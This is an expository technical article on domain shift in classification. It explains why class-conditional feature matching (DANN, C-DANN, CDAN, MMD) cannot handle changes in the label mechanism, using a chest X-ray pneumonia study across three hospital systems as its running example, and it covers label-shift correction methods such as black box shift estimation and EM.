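# Why matching class-conditional feature distributions fails when the label mechanism shifts between domains

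## Domains and the kinds of shift between them

A classifier is a model that predicts a label, such as a diagnosis, from an input, such as an X-ray image. Developers fit it to labelled examples, and the usual guarantees of accuracy hold only for new data from the same probability distribution as those examples. New data often come from another hospital, another country or a later year, and their distribution may differ. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, recommend the term dataset shift for any difference between the distribution of inputs and labels in training and the distribution in use. A common remedy, class-conditional matching, trains a model to compute features whose distribution within each class is the same in every training source. Whether this helps depends on what has changed between the sources and the place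 of use. Matching cannot give optimal predictions where the relation between the label and the features that determine it has changed.

### A pneumonia model in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays and tested them across three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and the Indiana University network. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia above a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5. A network trained on pooled NIH and Mount Sinai data scored 0.931 on new patients from those two systems and 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

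The hospitals differed in their pneumonia rates, their images and their labelling rules. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of the images carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The images also contained clues to their origin, such as the metal tokens that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right. A network trained to identify the hospital was correct on more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. The hospital was a strong predictor of the label on the pooled data, where ranking patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Mount Sinai also used a looser labelling standard than the other two sites. Its software, which labelled images from the radiologists' written reports, counted a case as positive when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

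Zech and colleagues could not determine how much each difference contributed to the loss in Indiana. The figure of 0.815 is also uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885) because there were only 39 positive images there.

### Domains, predictors and loss

A domain is a joint distribution P(X, Y) of inputs X and labels Y. The survey *Domain Generalization* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses the same definition. Each hospital system above is a domain. A source domain supplies labelled training data, and the target domain is where people use the predictor. Most modern classifiers first compute a representation Z, a list of numerical features, from X and then predict Y from Z.

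A loss function L assigns a cost to each prediction, given the true label. The simplest charges 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one. The expected loss of a predictor f in domain d is the average cost over that domain:

R_d(f) = E_d[ L(Y, f(X)) ]

The optimal predictor in d is the one with the lowest expected loss there, and the excess risk of any other predictor is its expected loss minus that minimum. Because the expected loss is an average over inputs, the optimal predictor makes the prediction with the lowest expected loss at each input x, which depends only on P_d(Y|X = x), the probabilities of the labels given that input. With the right-or-wrong loss, the best prediction is the most probable class. With the logarithmic loss that most neural networks train on, it is the full set of probabilities. How common x is in the domain affects the average loss but not the best prediction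 at x. Whether two domains have the same optimal predictor therefore depends mainly on whether P(Y|X) is the same in both, although under the right-or-wrong loss a small difference does not matter if the most probable class at each input is the same.

This treats the label as random even when the input is known. Older theory often assumed a fixed labelling function y = f(x) instead. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) drops that assumption to allow for label noise and for hidden factors that influence the label. Both are common in medicine, where two patients with near-identical X-rays can have different illnesses.

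### Two ways to factor a joint distribution

Any joint distribution splits into two factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

The standard kinds of shift correspond to changes in one factor or another.

- Covariate shift: P(X) differs between domains while P(Y|X) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night.
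- Label shift: P(Y) differs while P(X|Y) stays the same. A disease is more common in one place than another but looks the same in those who have it.
- Concept shift: P(Y|X) differs.

Label shift almost always causes concept shift. Suppose a shadow on the lung is ten times as frequent in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it, in every hospital. By Bayes' rule, the odds of pneumonia given the shadow are ten times the odds before seeing the image. Where 34.2% of patients have pneumonia, a patient with the shadow has it with probability 84%. Where 1.0% have it, the probability is 9%. The correct predictions for the same image are therefore opposite, although pneumonia looks the same in both places. The only exception is a task in which the input determines the label, because changing the class frequencies then cannot alter P(Y|X).

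Covariate shift does not change the optimal prediction at each input, but it can still hurt a model in practice. A model fitted to finite data tends to be less accurate where training inputs were sparse, and most of the target domain's inputs may fall there.

Label shift can hold for a representation Z even if it fails for the raw input. Under this condition, called generalised label shift, P(Z|Y) is the same across domains while P(Y) may differ. For example, two scanners might produce visibly different images of the same disease, but a model might compute features that do not depend on the scanner.

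### Causal and anticausal prediction

Which factors are likely to stay fixed depends on how the data arise. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, distinguish causal prediction, in which the input causes the label, from anticausal prediction, in which the label causes the input. Reading handwritten digits is anticausal because the digit a person intends to write causes the image. Diagnosing a disease from its symptoms is also anticausal. Predicting from a genomic sequence how a cell will splice it is causal.

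The key assumption is that the mechanism turning causes into effects is independent of the distribution of the causes, so a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other. In causal prediction, where X causes Y, the mechanism is P(Y|X). If the distribution of inputs changes and the mechanism does not, the result is covariate shift. In anticausal prediction, where Y causes X, the mechanism is P(X|Y). If class frequencies change while P(X|Y) stays fixed, the result is label shift, in which P(Y|X) changes because it depends on both P(X|Y) and P(Y). The assumption is plausible for natural processes but less secure for human institutions. For example, a hospital that sees a great deal of pneumonia may also begin to record the diagnosis more readily.

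In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) suggest testing the causal direction by asking whether the label could have come out differently if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. Editing a photograph of a skin lesion would not change a biopsy result, so predicting that result from the photograph is anticausal. The edit could well change a dermatologist's verdict of "benign" or "suspicious" based on the photograph, so predicting the verdict is causal. The direction is less clear for a radiologist's report, which reflects the image but may also reflect blood tests that the image does not show. In the pneumonia data, the disease causes a shadow, the radiologist describes the shadow, and software turns the description into a label. Predicting the disease is therefore anticausal, while predicting the label in the dataset is largely causal.

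In *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) model an image as generated from two hidden sets of factors. The causal features, X_c, determine the label. The non-causal features, X_n, are everything else, such as background, lighting and pose, and may correlate with X_c. In a photograph of a cow, the animal's shape belongs to X_c and the pasture to X_n. The label mechanism is P(Y|X_c), the conditional distribution of the label given the causal features. Zhang and colleagues assume that this mechanism is the same in every domain and that only the joint distribution of X_c and X_n varies. Under a label-mechanism shift, P(Y|X_c) differs between source and target, which violates this assumption.

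The definition fits tasks in which a person or process assigns the label based on X_c. In a purely anticausal task, the probability of a disease given its signs follows from how common the disease is and which signs it produces. That probability can change without any mechanism changing, so such a change is best distinguished from a label-mechanism shift.

### Why P(Y|X) can differ between domains

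P(Y|X) can change between domains because class frequencies change. A patient with a fever and a cough may well have influenza in January, but in July the same symptoms probably have another cause, even though influenza produces the same symptoms all year round. Class frequencies can also differ under covariate shift, where P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, a clinic with older patients will record more high blood pressure than a clinic with younger ones, even if every reading leads to the same label in both.

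P(Y|X) can also differ because a correlated but non-causal feature has changed its association with the label. On a dairy farm, a blurred brown shape in a green field is probably a cow. In a city park, the same shape on the same grass is probably a dog. The blur matters here. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, the label depends on the image only through the causal features, which gives

P_d(y|x) = Σ P(y|x_c) P_d(x_c|x)

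where the sum runs over the possible values of the causal features. If the image shows the animal clearly, x fixes x_c, and the background makes no difference to the correct answer in any domain. If the image leaves the animal in doubt, the background is real evidence about it, and how much it is worth varies from place to place. A classifier can go wrong even on clear images, though, if its representation Z has picked up the grass and missed the animal. P(Y|Z) then changes between farm and park although P(Y|X) does not.

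Zech and colleagues produced this effect on purpose. They assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from NIH and half from Mount Sinai, keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varying the rate at each hospital. With 5% at both, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the two hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana, because features that identified the hospital now strongly predicted pneumonia in the training data but were useless elsewhere. Mount Sinai's looser labels could have contributed to the gap, since nearly all the positive cases now came from there. But there was also a gap with the reverse split, where almost all the pneumonia cases came from NIH and the network scored 0.849 on the two hospitals and 0.683 in Indiana.

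The remaining kind of shift is a change in the label mechanism. Suppose one clinic records high blood pressure at readings of 140 and above, and another at 130 and above. A patient at 135 is healthy in the first clinic's records and ill in the second's. Even if the clinics' patients are alike and the measurement captures the causal feature perfectly, no single rule predicts both clinics' labels. Castro and colleagues call the equivalent in medical imaging annotation shift, and list differing grading scales and levels of expertise among its sources. In their judgement, it has no clear solution without explicit assumptions about how the labelling changed, and correcting it may require experts to relabel part of the data.

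Chest X-rays show how large such differences can be. *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* (Cohen, Hashir and colleagues, 2020) compares the original labels of NIH images with labels that other groups later gave the same images for the same conditions. For pneumonia, agreement on positive cases, measured by the F1 score (100% is perfect agreement), was as low as 10%. Since the images were the same, neither the mix of patients nor the scanner can explain the disagreement. Some of it is surely error rather than a different standard, because even three raters working on one relabelling project failed to agree on 10% of images for airspace opacity, a common finding. Errors still count as part of the label mechanism if one dataset has more of them than another.

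### The usage of "concept shift"

Authors use the term "concept shift" for all of these situations. Cohen and colleagues use it for differing annotation standards, and Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, likewise trace it to changes in diagnostic criteria, clinical guidelines or outcome definitions. Zhang and colleagues use it where the label mechanism is fixed and only the association between causal and non-causal features has changed. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) defines it as any change in P(Y|X), which also includes the effect of new class frequencies. Others also require P(X) to stay the same, as *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) does under the name "concept drift". Moreno-Torres and colleagues require a fixed P(X) for causal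 problems, and a fixed P(Y) with a changed P(X|Y) for anticausal ones.

The term "label shift" is also ambiguous. In the transportation paper it means a change in P(Y) with P(Y|X) fixed, while Zhou and colleagues use it for a change in the set of possible labels. Label shift in the sense defined above is also called prior probability shift, target shift or prevalence shift.

From here on, concept shift means any difference in P(Y|X) between domains, whatever its cause, and label-mechanism shift means a difference in P(Y|X_c). The broad sense of concept shift suits real cases better than the narrow one because two hospitals, for example, usually differ in both P(X) and P(Y|X). Moreno-Torres and colleagues left this combination unnamed and, in 2012, considered it impossible to solve.

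### Domain generalisation and domain adaptation

Methods for handling shift differ in which target data they may use. Domain generalisation learns only from source domains, without any target data. Zhou and colleagues trace the problem to 2011 work on classifying cells in blood samples, where each patient is a separate domain and collecting data from every new patient in advance is impractical. Domain adaptation learns from source domains and some target data. The target data are usually unlabelled, a setting that Zhang, Gong and Schölkopf (2015), in *Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, call unsupervised domain adaptation. Test-time training lies between the two. It adjusts the model during use, on as little as one unlabelled target input.

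Researchers usually test domain generalisation by training on all but one of the domains in a collection and testing on the one left out, which serves as the target. They can easily use target data by accident if they also use data from that domain to choose between versions of the model. Zhou and colleagues advise caution with results obtained that way.

We can estimate a new hospital's P(X) from unlabelled X-rays, and labelled ones also show how its radiologists assign diagnoses. A domain generalisation method is trained without either, so it relies entirely on assumptions about how the new hospital resembles the old ones.

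## How marginal and class-conditional matching work

Matching methods assume that some features of an X-ray have the same distribution in every hospital, and they train a model to compute those features. Early methods used marginal matching, which matches the overall feature distribution P(Z) across hospitals. Researchers later responded to the failures of marginal matching with class-conditional matching, which compares hospitals one class at a time.

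### Marginal matching

Researchers first developed marginal matching for unsupervised domain adaptation from a single source. The motivation was a bound that Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved in the 2000s. Leaving out the terms for limited data, it is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d(P_S(X), P_T(X)) + β

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the error rates of a classifier h in the source and the target. The distance d measures how well a second classifier can tell source inputs from target inputs, and β is the lowest combined error that a single classifier can achieve across both domains. The same bound holds with a representation Z in place of X. Developers can estimate the source error and the distance without target labels, but they cannot estimate β.

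Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, turned the bound into a training method known as DANN. A DANN has three parts. A feature extractor computes Z from X, a label predictor predicts Y from Z, and a domain classifier, or discriminator, predicts from Z whether the input came from the source or the target. The feature extractor and label predictor minimise

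L_label − λ L_domain

while the discriminator minimises L_domain. L_label is the average loss of the label predictor on source examples, L_domain is the average loss of the discriminator on examples from both domains, and λ sets the weight of the matching.

Each training step takes a batch of labelled source inputs and unlabelled target inputs, computes their features and both losses, and uses the gradients to update the network. The label predictor and the discriminator are each updated to lower their own loss, while the feature extractor is updated to lower the label loss and raise the discriminator's loss. Ganin and colleagues implemented this with a gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the discriminator. The layer passes features forward unchanged and flips the sign of the gradient on the way back. If training succeeds, the discriminator can do no better than guess, so it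 can't detect a difference in P(Z) between the domains.

The discriminator's error rate e also gives a measure of the distance between the domains, 2(1 − 2e), which is 0 when the discriminator does no better than guessing and 2 when it makes no errors. The network that recognised the hospital in over 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays had an error rate below 0.1%, so the distance between those two domains is almost 2.

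In a small test, Ganin and colleagues used two interlocking crescents of points as the two classes and rotated them by 35° to make the target domain. An ordinary network misclassified part of the rotated data, while DANN classified every point correctly in both domains.

Other methods replace the discriminator with a formula. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) converts each feature vector z into a list of statistics ψ(z) and compares their averages:

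MMD² = ‖ E_S[ψ(Z)] − E_T[ψ(Z)] ‖²

If ψ(z) is z, the MMD compares only the mean features. *Domain Adaptation Using a Three-Way Decision Improves the Identification of Autism Patients* uses this form on brain scans from several sites. With a richer ψ, such as the infinite list that a Gaussian kernel defines, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The CORAL method lies in between and matches the means and covariances of the features.

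Domain generalisation has no target inputs, so these methods compare the source domains with one another. For example, a discriminator learns to identify which source each input came from.

### Why matching P(Z) is not enough

Reducing the first two terms of the bound can increase β. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with a single number as input. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and have label 1 above −0.5. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and have label 1 below 1.5. A rule that predicts 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 is perfect in both domains.

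Now suppose the feature extractor adds 1 to negative inputs and subtracts 1 from positive ones. Z is then spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both domains, so P(Z) matches exactly. But the label is 1 above 0.5 in the source and below 0.5 in the target, so any prediction from Z that is right in one domain is wrong in the other. The two error rates therefore always add up to 1. Matching has raised β from 0 to 1, and a classifier with no source errors gets every target input wrong.

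Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation*, call a feature like this one label-flipping, because its correlation with the label reverses between source and target. Formally, f(X) is a label-flipping feature if, for some class y,

ρ_S(f(X), 1[Y = y]) · ρ_T(f(X), 1[Y = y]) < 0

where ρ is the correlation within a domain and 1[Y = y] equals 1 for examples of class y and 0 for all others. Image brightness would be label-flipping if pneumonia patients had brighter images than other patients in one hospital and darker ones in another. The overall distribution of brightness could still be the same in both hospitals, so marginal matching would accept the feature. Detecting the reversal directly requires target labels.

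Marginal matching also causes errors when the class frequencies differ, even if no feature flips. Zhao and colleagues proved a lower bound on the combined error for two classes, and Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, extended it to any number of classes:

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ ( √D_JS(P_S(Y), P_T(Y)) − √D_JS(P_S(Z), P_T(Z)) )²

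D_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no overlap. The bound applies when the labels differ between domains at least as much as the features do. If P(Z) matches perfectly and the source error is zero, it reduces to

ε_T ≥ ½ D_JS(P_S(Y), P_T(Y))

The target error is therefore at least half the divergence between the label distributions, however much data the developers have.

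The model computes its predictions from the features Z, so if P(Z) is the same in both domains, it predicts each class at the same rate in both. If the true class frequencies differ, some of those predictions must be wrong. For example, 34.2% of images at Mount Sinai have a pneumonia label, compared with 1.0% at Indiana. If a network made no errors at Mount Sinai and its feature distribution were identical at the two sites, it would predict pneumonia for 34.2% of the Indiana images, and at least 33.2% of its predictions there would be wrong. A model that never predicted pneumonia would be wrong on 1.0% of the Indiana images.

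The formula gives a much weaker guarantee in this case. The divergence between the two label distributions is about 0.17, which implies a target error of at least 8%. Zhao and colleagues note that their bound is not the tightest possible. In their one-number example, the bound is zero because the classes are equally common in both domains, even though the error rates add up to 1.

They also trained DANN to transfer between datasets of handwritten and photographed digits with different class frequencies. In all four transfers they plotted, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. The bound would predict this decline if further training improved the match between source and target features. Without target labels, a developer would not see the decline or know when to stop training.

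### Matching within each class

Earlier methods for domain generalisation matched marginal distributions on the assumption that P(Y|X) is stable and only P(X) varies. Li, Gong and colleagues (2018) argued in *Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Representations* that this assumption often fails. It is plausible in causal prediction, but in anticausal prediction P(Y|X) usually changes along with P(X). They therefore matched P(Z|Y), using the source labels to compare sick patients with sick patients and healthy patients with healthy ones. Earlier methods had left these labels out of the matching.

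Matching P(Z|Y) removes the conflict with the lower bound. Two hospitals can have the same P(Z|Y) but different P(Z) because one has more sick patients. *Towards Conditional Feature Alignment for Cross-Domain Counting* (Liang, Liu et al., 2025) shows that if P(Z|Y) matches and Z reveals the class, the divergence between the feature distributions equals the divergence between the label distributions, so the lower bound is zero. With two classes, matching also rules out features whose correlation with the label changes sign between the matched domains. The sign depends on which class has the higher average value of the feature, and those averages are the same in both domains.

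For M source domains and K classes, the training objective is to find a feature extractor φ, with Z = φ(X), and a classifier g that minimise

(1/M) Σ_m R_m(g∘φ) + (λ / KM²) Σ_y Σ_{m≠m′} D( P_m(Z|Y=y), P_m′(Z|Y=y) )

The first sum is the average classification loss over the sources. The second adds up the distance D between two sources' feature distributions for the same class, over every class y and every pair of sources m and m′. D can be the MMD or a discriminator-based distance. With λ = 0, the objective is empirical risk minimisation, which is ordinary training on all the sources.

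With three hospitals, two diagnoses and the MMD, one training step goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of labelled images from each hospital.
2. Compute the features and predictions for every image, and average the classification loss.
3. Sort the feature vectors into six groups, one for each combination of hospital and diagnosis.
4. For each diagnosis, compute the MMD between each pair of hospitals. This gives six distances, which form the matching penalty.
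5. Add the penalty, multiplied by its weight, to the classification loss, and change the parameters of φ and g in the direction that reduces the total.

Rare classes make the third and fourth steps unreliable. A random batch of 100 NIH images would contain about one with a pneumonia label, and a single image says little about a distribution. Li and colleagues warn that matching small classes separately can overfit. They add a second penalty, which compares the domains after giving every class equal weight:

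P̄_m(Z) = (1/K) Σ_y P_m(Z|Y=y)

This comparison uses all the classes together, and differences in class frequency do not affect it.

### Conditionally invariant components

The features that class-conditional matching looks for have a name. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Transferable Components*, defined conditional invariant components as components of the input whose distribution given the label is the same in every domain. They considered only linear combinations of the original inputs. Wu and colleagues allow any function φ and call φ(X) a set of conditionally invariant components if

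P_m(φ(X)|Y=y) = P_T(φ(X)|Y=y)

for every source m and every class y, where P_T is the target distribution.

A constant representation satisfies this definition. If φ(X) = 0 for every image, the features have the same distribution in every class and every hospital, so the matching penalty is zero, but Z contains no information about the diagnosis. Gong and colleagues exclude such cases by calling a transformation trivial if its class-conditional distributions are linearly dependent. With two classes, that means Z has the same distribution in both. A small matching penalty therefore doesn't show that a representation is useful. Only the classification loss rewards features that predict the label, and the matching penalty can outweigh it when λ is large.

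Matching can also lose information in less extreme ways. Wu and colleagues point out that requiring invariance across many sources can discard features that would have helped in the target, and that such methods are often not the most accurate.

### The main variants

Versions of class-conditional matching differ in how they measure the distance between distributions and in where they get each example's class. Conditional domain-adversarial networks (C-DANN) use discriminators to measure distance. Zhang and colleagues describe the method as training K + 2 classifiers for K classes: one discriminator for each class, one for the distribution with equal class weights, and the label predictor. They consider C-DANN better than DANN in one respect, which is that it does not require the causal features to be equally common in every domain.

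Conditional MMD methods compare average statistics within each class. For example, the method of Li and colleagues adds up, for each class, the squared distances between each domain's average ψ and the average across domains. Conditional CORAL matches the mean and covariance of each class across domains. It needs fewer statistics, but two distributions can have the same mean and covariance and still differ in shape. Wu and colleagues call the general objective above, with any choice of D, the conditional invariant penalty.

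All these versions need labels in every domain they match. In unsupervised domain adaptation the target has no labels, so methods need a substitute. Gong and colleagues reweight the source classes until the resulting P(Z) matches the target's. Under certain conditions on the class distributions, this implies that P(Z|Y) matches too.

*Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (Long, Cao and colleagues, 2017) uses the classifier's predictions instead. Its method, CDAN, has a single discriminator whose input is the outer product of the features and the predicted class probabilities. For an image with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, this is one copy of the feature vector multiplied by 0.9 and another by 0.1. The discriminator can therefore compare features class by class. With 500 features and 10 classes, the outer product has 5,000 entries. Above 4,096 entries, CDAN switches to a random projection.

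Despite its name, CDAN is closer to marginal matching than to C-DANN. Long and colleagues motivate the outer product by noting that, with true labels, its average contains the mean features of each class. Each mean is multiplied by the frequency of its class, so matching the average also pushes the class frequencies together. Tachet des Combes and colleagues showed that their lower bound also applies to CDAN. *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) proves that CDAN and DANN have the same objective if both domains share a classifier and the discriminators are unlimited. The predictions are then a fixed function of Z, so they give the discriminator no information beyond Z. CDAN beat earlier methods on five benchmarks when it appeared. By this argument, the gain must come from making the comparison easier for a discriminator of limited size.

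### Agreement with the target is an assumption

In domain generalisation, the matching penalty compares only the source domains with each other. With three source hospitals, it compares three pairs, none of which includes the hospital where the model will be used. Feature distributions can match perfectly across the three sources and still differ at that hospital.

Wu and colleagues describe agreement with the target as a hope. They argue that features that stay invariant across very different sources are likely to stay invariant in the target. This argument is more convincing when the sources differ from each other in the same ways that the target is likely to differ from them. For example, data from ten hospitals with the same brand of scanner provide little evidence about whether features will stay invariant on another brand.

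Li and colleagues also assume that the target has the same class frequencies as the pooled sources, which they need to guarantee that the joint distribution of Z and Y is the same in the target. They argue that violating this assumption usually matters little if Z is strongly related to the label. That is reasonable if Z almost determines the class, but not if Z is only moderately informative, like the lung shadow that required opposite predictions in two hospitals. Methods that adjust for the new class frequencies can correct for a violation, but they need information about the target.

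Early benchmark results gave little reason to prefer matching over ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods on seven image collections, including the matching methods DANN, C-DANN, CORAL and MMD. It concluded that empirical risk minimisation, carefully implemented with a modern network and varied training images, performed as well as the best methods available in 2020. On Office-Home, a collection of images of everyday objects, it averaged 67.5% accuracy on unseen domains, compared with 65.5% for the best earlier published result.

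### Use in 2025 and 2026

Both kinds of matching remain in use, often as one component of a larger system. *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy* (2026) uses DANN, with essentially the 2015 objective, to identify radioactive materials from their gamma-ray spectra. *Device Invariance using Domain Adaptation on Acoustic Scene Classification* (2026) uses CDAN to adapt a classifier of sound recordings from one recording device to another, and *IDAL* (2025) builds an image classifier on CDAN's conditional discriminator.

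Liang and colleagues use class-conditional matching to count people in crowds and cells under a microscope. The label is a map of how densely the objects occur, and a crowded target should produce different features from a sparse source. Matching P(Z) would suppress that difference. Their method instead divides each image into foreground and background and matches each part separately. It divides target images using the model's own density predictions. If those predictions assign at most a fraction e of the examples in either domain to the wrong part, the matching loss changes by at most 2Be, where B is the largest possible loss on one example.

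Liang and colleagues also tested a version for domain generalisation, which trains on source images and artificially altered copies of them. In one transfer between crowd scenes with different weather and density, the average counting error was 90.5 people, down from 216.3 with the method they had built on. This gain was particularly large, and their other results ranged from competitive to improved. They state that even perfect conditional matching does not by itself guarantee a lower target error.

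Wu and colleagues combine the two kinds of matching. They find conditionally invariant components from several labelled sources, then use these components to guide marginal matching on the unlabelled target. In the causal models they analyse, this makes the method less likely to select label-flipping features. It also recovers some useful features that matching across the sources alone would discard.

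## Label shift, the case that class-conditional matching can handle

If class-conditional matching succeeds in the target as well as in the sources, generalised label shift holds and the domains differ only in how common each class is. A classifier fitted to the sources can still be wrong in the target, because its predictions depend on the sources' class frequencies. A developer who knows or can estimate the target's class frequencies can correct the classifier without target labels.

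### Correcting the predictions

Write s for the source and t for the target. Bayes' rule gives the probability of class y given features z in each domain:

P_s(y|z) = P(z|y) P_s(y) / P_s(z)

P_t(y|z) = P(z|y) P_t(y) / P_t(z)

The factor P(z|y) is the same in both lines, so dividing one by the other removes it. What remains is

P_t(y|z) = w_y P_s(y|z) / Σ_k w_k P_s(k|z), where w_y = P_t(y) / P_s(y)

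The correction multiplies each source probability by the ratio of the class's target frequency to its source frequency, then rescales the results to add up to 1. It works only if every class in the target also occurs in the source.

Suppose a model computes one feature from a chest X-ray, with Z = 1 if it finds a shadow on the lung and Z = 0 if it doesn't. In every hospital it finds a shadow in 90% of patients with pneumonia (Y = 1) and in 10% of patients without it (Y = 0), so the features match perfectly within each class. Half of the source patients have pneumonia, and a source patient with a shadow has it with probability 0.9. If only 10% of target patients have pneumonia, the weights are w_1 = 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and w_0 = 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and the probability for a patient with a shadow becomes

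0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 1.8 × 0.1) = 0.5

| Patients with pneumonia in the target | Probability of pneumonia given a shadow | Error rate of the source rule | Lowest possible error rate using Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 0.50 | 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 0.32 | 10% | 5% |

The source rule predicts pneumonia whenever there is a shadow. It is wrong for 10% of the patients in each class, so its error rate is 10% whatever the class frequencies. When only 5% of patients have pneumonia, the best prediction is "healthy" even for a patient with a shadow, and predicting "healthy" for everyone is wrong only 5% of the time. The source rule then has an excess risk of 5 percentage points despite perfect matching. With the logarithmic loss, the source model already has an excess risk when 10% of patients have pneumonia, because it gives a patient with a shadow a 0.9 probability of pneumonia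 when the correct probability is 0.5.

### Estimating the weights from unlabelled data

A new hospital may not know its class frequencies, but it can estimate them from unlabelled X-rays. Let Ŷ be the prediction of a classifier that uses only Z. Because P(Z|Y) is the same in both domains, so is P(Ŷ|Y), and the frequency of each prediction in the target is

P_t(Ŷ = i) = Σ_j P_s(Ŷ = i | Y = j) P_t(Y = j) = Σ_j C_ij w_j

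The confusion matrix C has entries C_ij = P_s(Ŷ = i, Y = j), the share of source examples that belong to class j and receive prediction i. Developers can measure C on labelled source data. If μ is the vector of prediction frequencies in the target, then μ = Cw, so w = C⁻¹μ.

In the example, with pneumonia listed first, C has rows (0.45, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.45). Among 100 target patients, of whom 10 have pneumonia, the classifier predicts pneumonia for 9 of those 10 and for 9 of the other 90. The prediction frequencies are therefore 0.18 and 0.82, and the weights solve

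0.45 w_1 + 0.05 w_0 = 0.18

0.05 w_1 + 0.45 w_0 = 0.82

The solution is w = (0.2, 1.8), which implies the correct pneumonia rate of 10%. Simply counting positive predictions would have given 18%.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) introduced this estimator for modern classifiers as black box shift estimation in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. It works even if the classifier is biased, inaccurate or badly calibrated, as long as C is invertible. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) shows that the predictions determine the weights if and only if C is invertible. For example, C is not invertible if the model finds shadows equally often in sick and healthy patients, since the number of shadows then doesn't depend on the number of sick patients.

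A weak classifier makes the estimate unstable well before C stops being invertible. In the example, the frequency of positive predictions is 0.1 + 0.8p, where p is the pneumonia rate, so an error of one percentage point in that frequency shifts the estimate of p by 1.25 points. If the model instead found shadows in 55% of sick patients and 45% of healthy ones, the same error would shift the estimate by 10 points. Sampling noise can also produce impossible answers. If a small target sample happened to contain only 8% positive predictions, the formula would give a negative pneumonia rate. Tachet des Combes and colleagues therefore replace the inversion with a constrained fit:

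minimise ½ ‖μ̂ − Ĉw‖² subject to w ≥ 0 and Σ_y w_y P_s(y) = 1

where the hats mark estimates from finite samples. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) gives up the single estimate and computes a region that contains the true weights with a chosen level of confidence.

The main alternative is the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. It starts from the source class frequencies, corrects the class probabilities of every target input, and averages them to get a new estimate of the target frequencies. It repeats these steps with each new estimate until the estimate stops changing. In the example, the estimated pneumonia rate goes from 50% to 24.4%, 16.2%, 13.2% and eventually 10%. EM uses the full probabilities rather than only the predicted class, so it depends on those probabilities being accurate in the source. According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*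 (2026), EM with recalibrated probabilities had clearly outperformed the confusion-matrix methods in earlier comparisons. The paper's own method, LEIP, was consistently more accurate than EM on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two standard image collections. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) extends EM to labels that need not come from a finite set of classes.

These estimates are reliable only if P(Z|Y) is the same in both domains. Suppose the new hospital's pneumonia rate is still 50%, but its scanner hides most shadows and positive predictions again fall to 18%. The formula would still return w = (0.2, 1.8) and make the predictions worse. A change in the label mechanism could also produce the 18% share. With a single yes-or-no feature, unlabelled data contradict the assumption only if the share of positive predictions is below 10% or above 90%, which no mixture of the two classes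 could produce. Richer features allow stricter checks, because the whole target distribution P_t(Z) must be a mixture of the source's class distributions.

### The guarantee under generalised label shift

Tachet des Combes and colleagues proved that if Z satisfies generalised label shift, every classifier that uses only Z has

ε_S + ε_T ≤ 2 max_y P_S(Ŷ ≠ y | Y = y)

where ε_S and ε_T are its error rates in the source and the target. They call the maximum on the right the balanced error rate. It is the source error rate within the class where the classifier does worst, and developers can measure it without target data. The reason for the bound is simple. The error rate within each class is the same in both domains, and a domain's overall error rate is an average of these class error rates, so neither overall rate can exceed the largest of them.

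The source rule in the pneumonia example has a balanced error rate of 10%, so the theorem limits the sum of its source and target error rates to 20%, and the sum is exactly 20% at any class frequencies. The theorem does not compare a classifier with the best one available. At a frequency of 5%, another classifier using the same feature makes half as many errors as the source rule. The bound can also be useless when the representation is bad. A constant Z satisfies generalised label shift, but a classifier that gives everyone the same prediction is always wrong on the other class. Its balanced error rate is 100%, so the bound is 200%, which every classifier satisfies.

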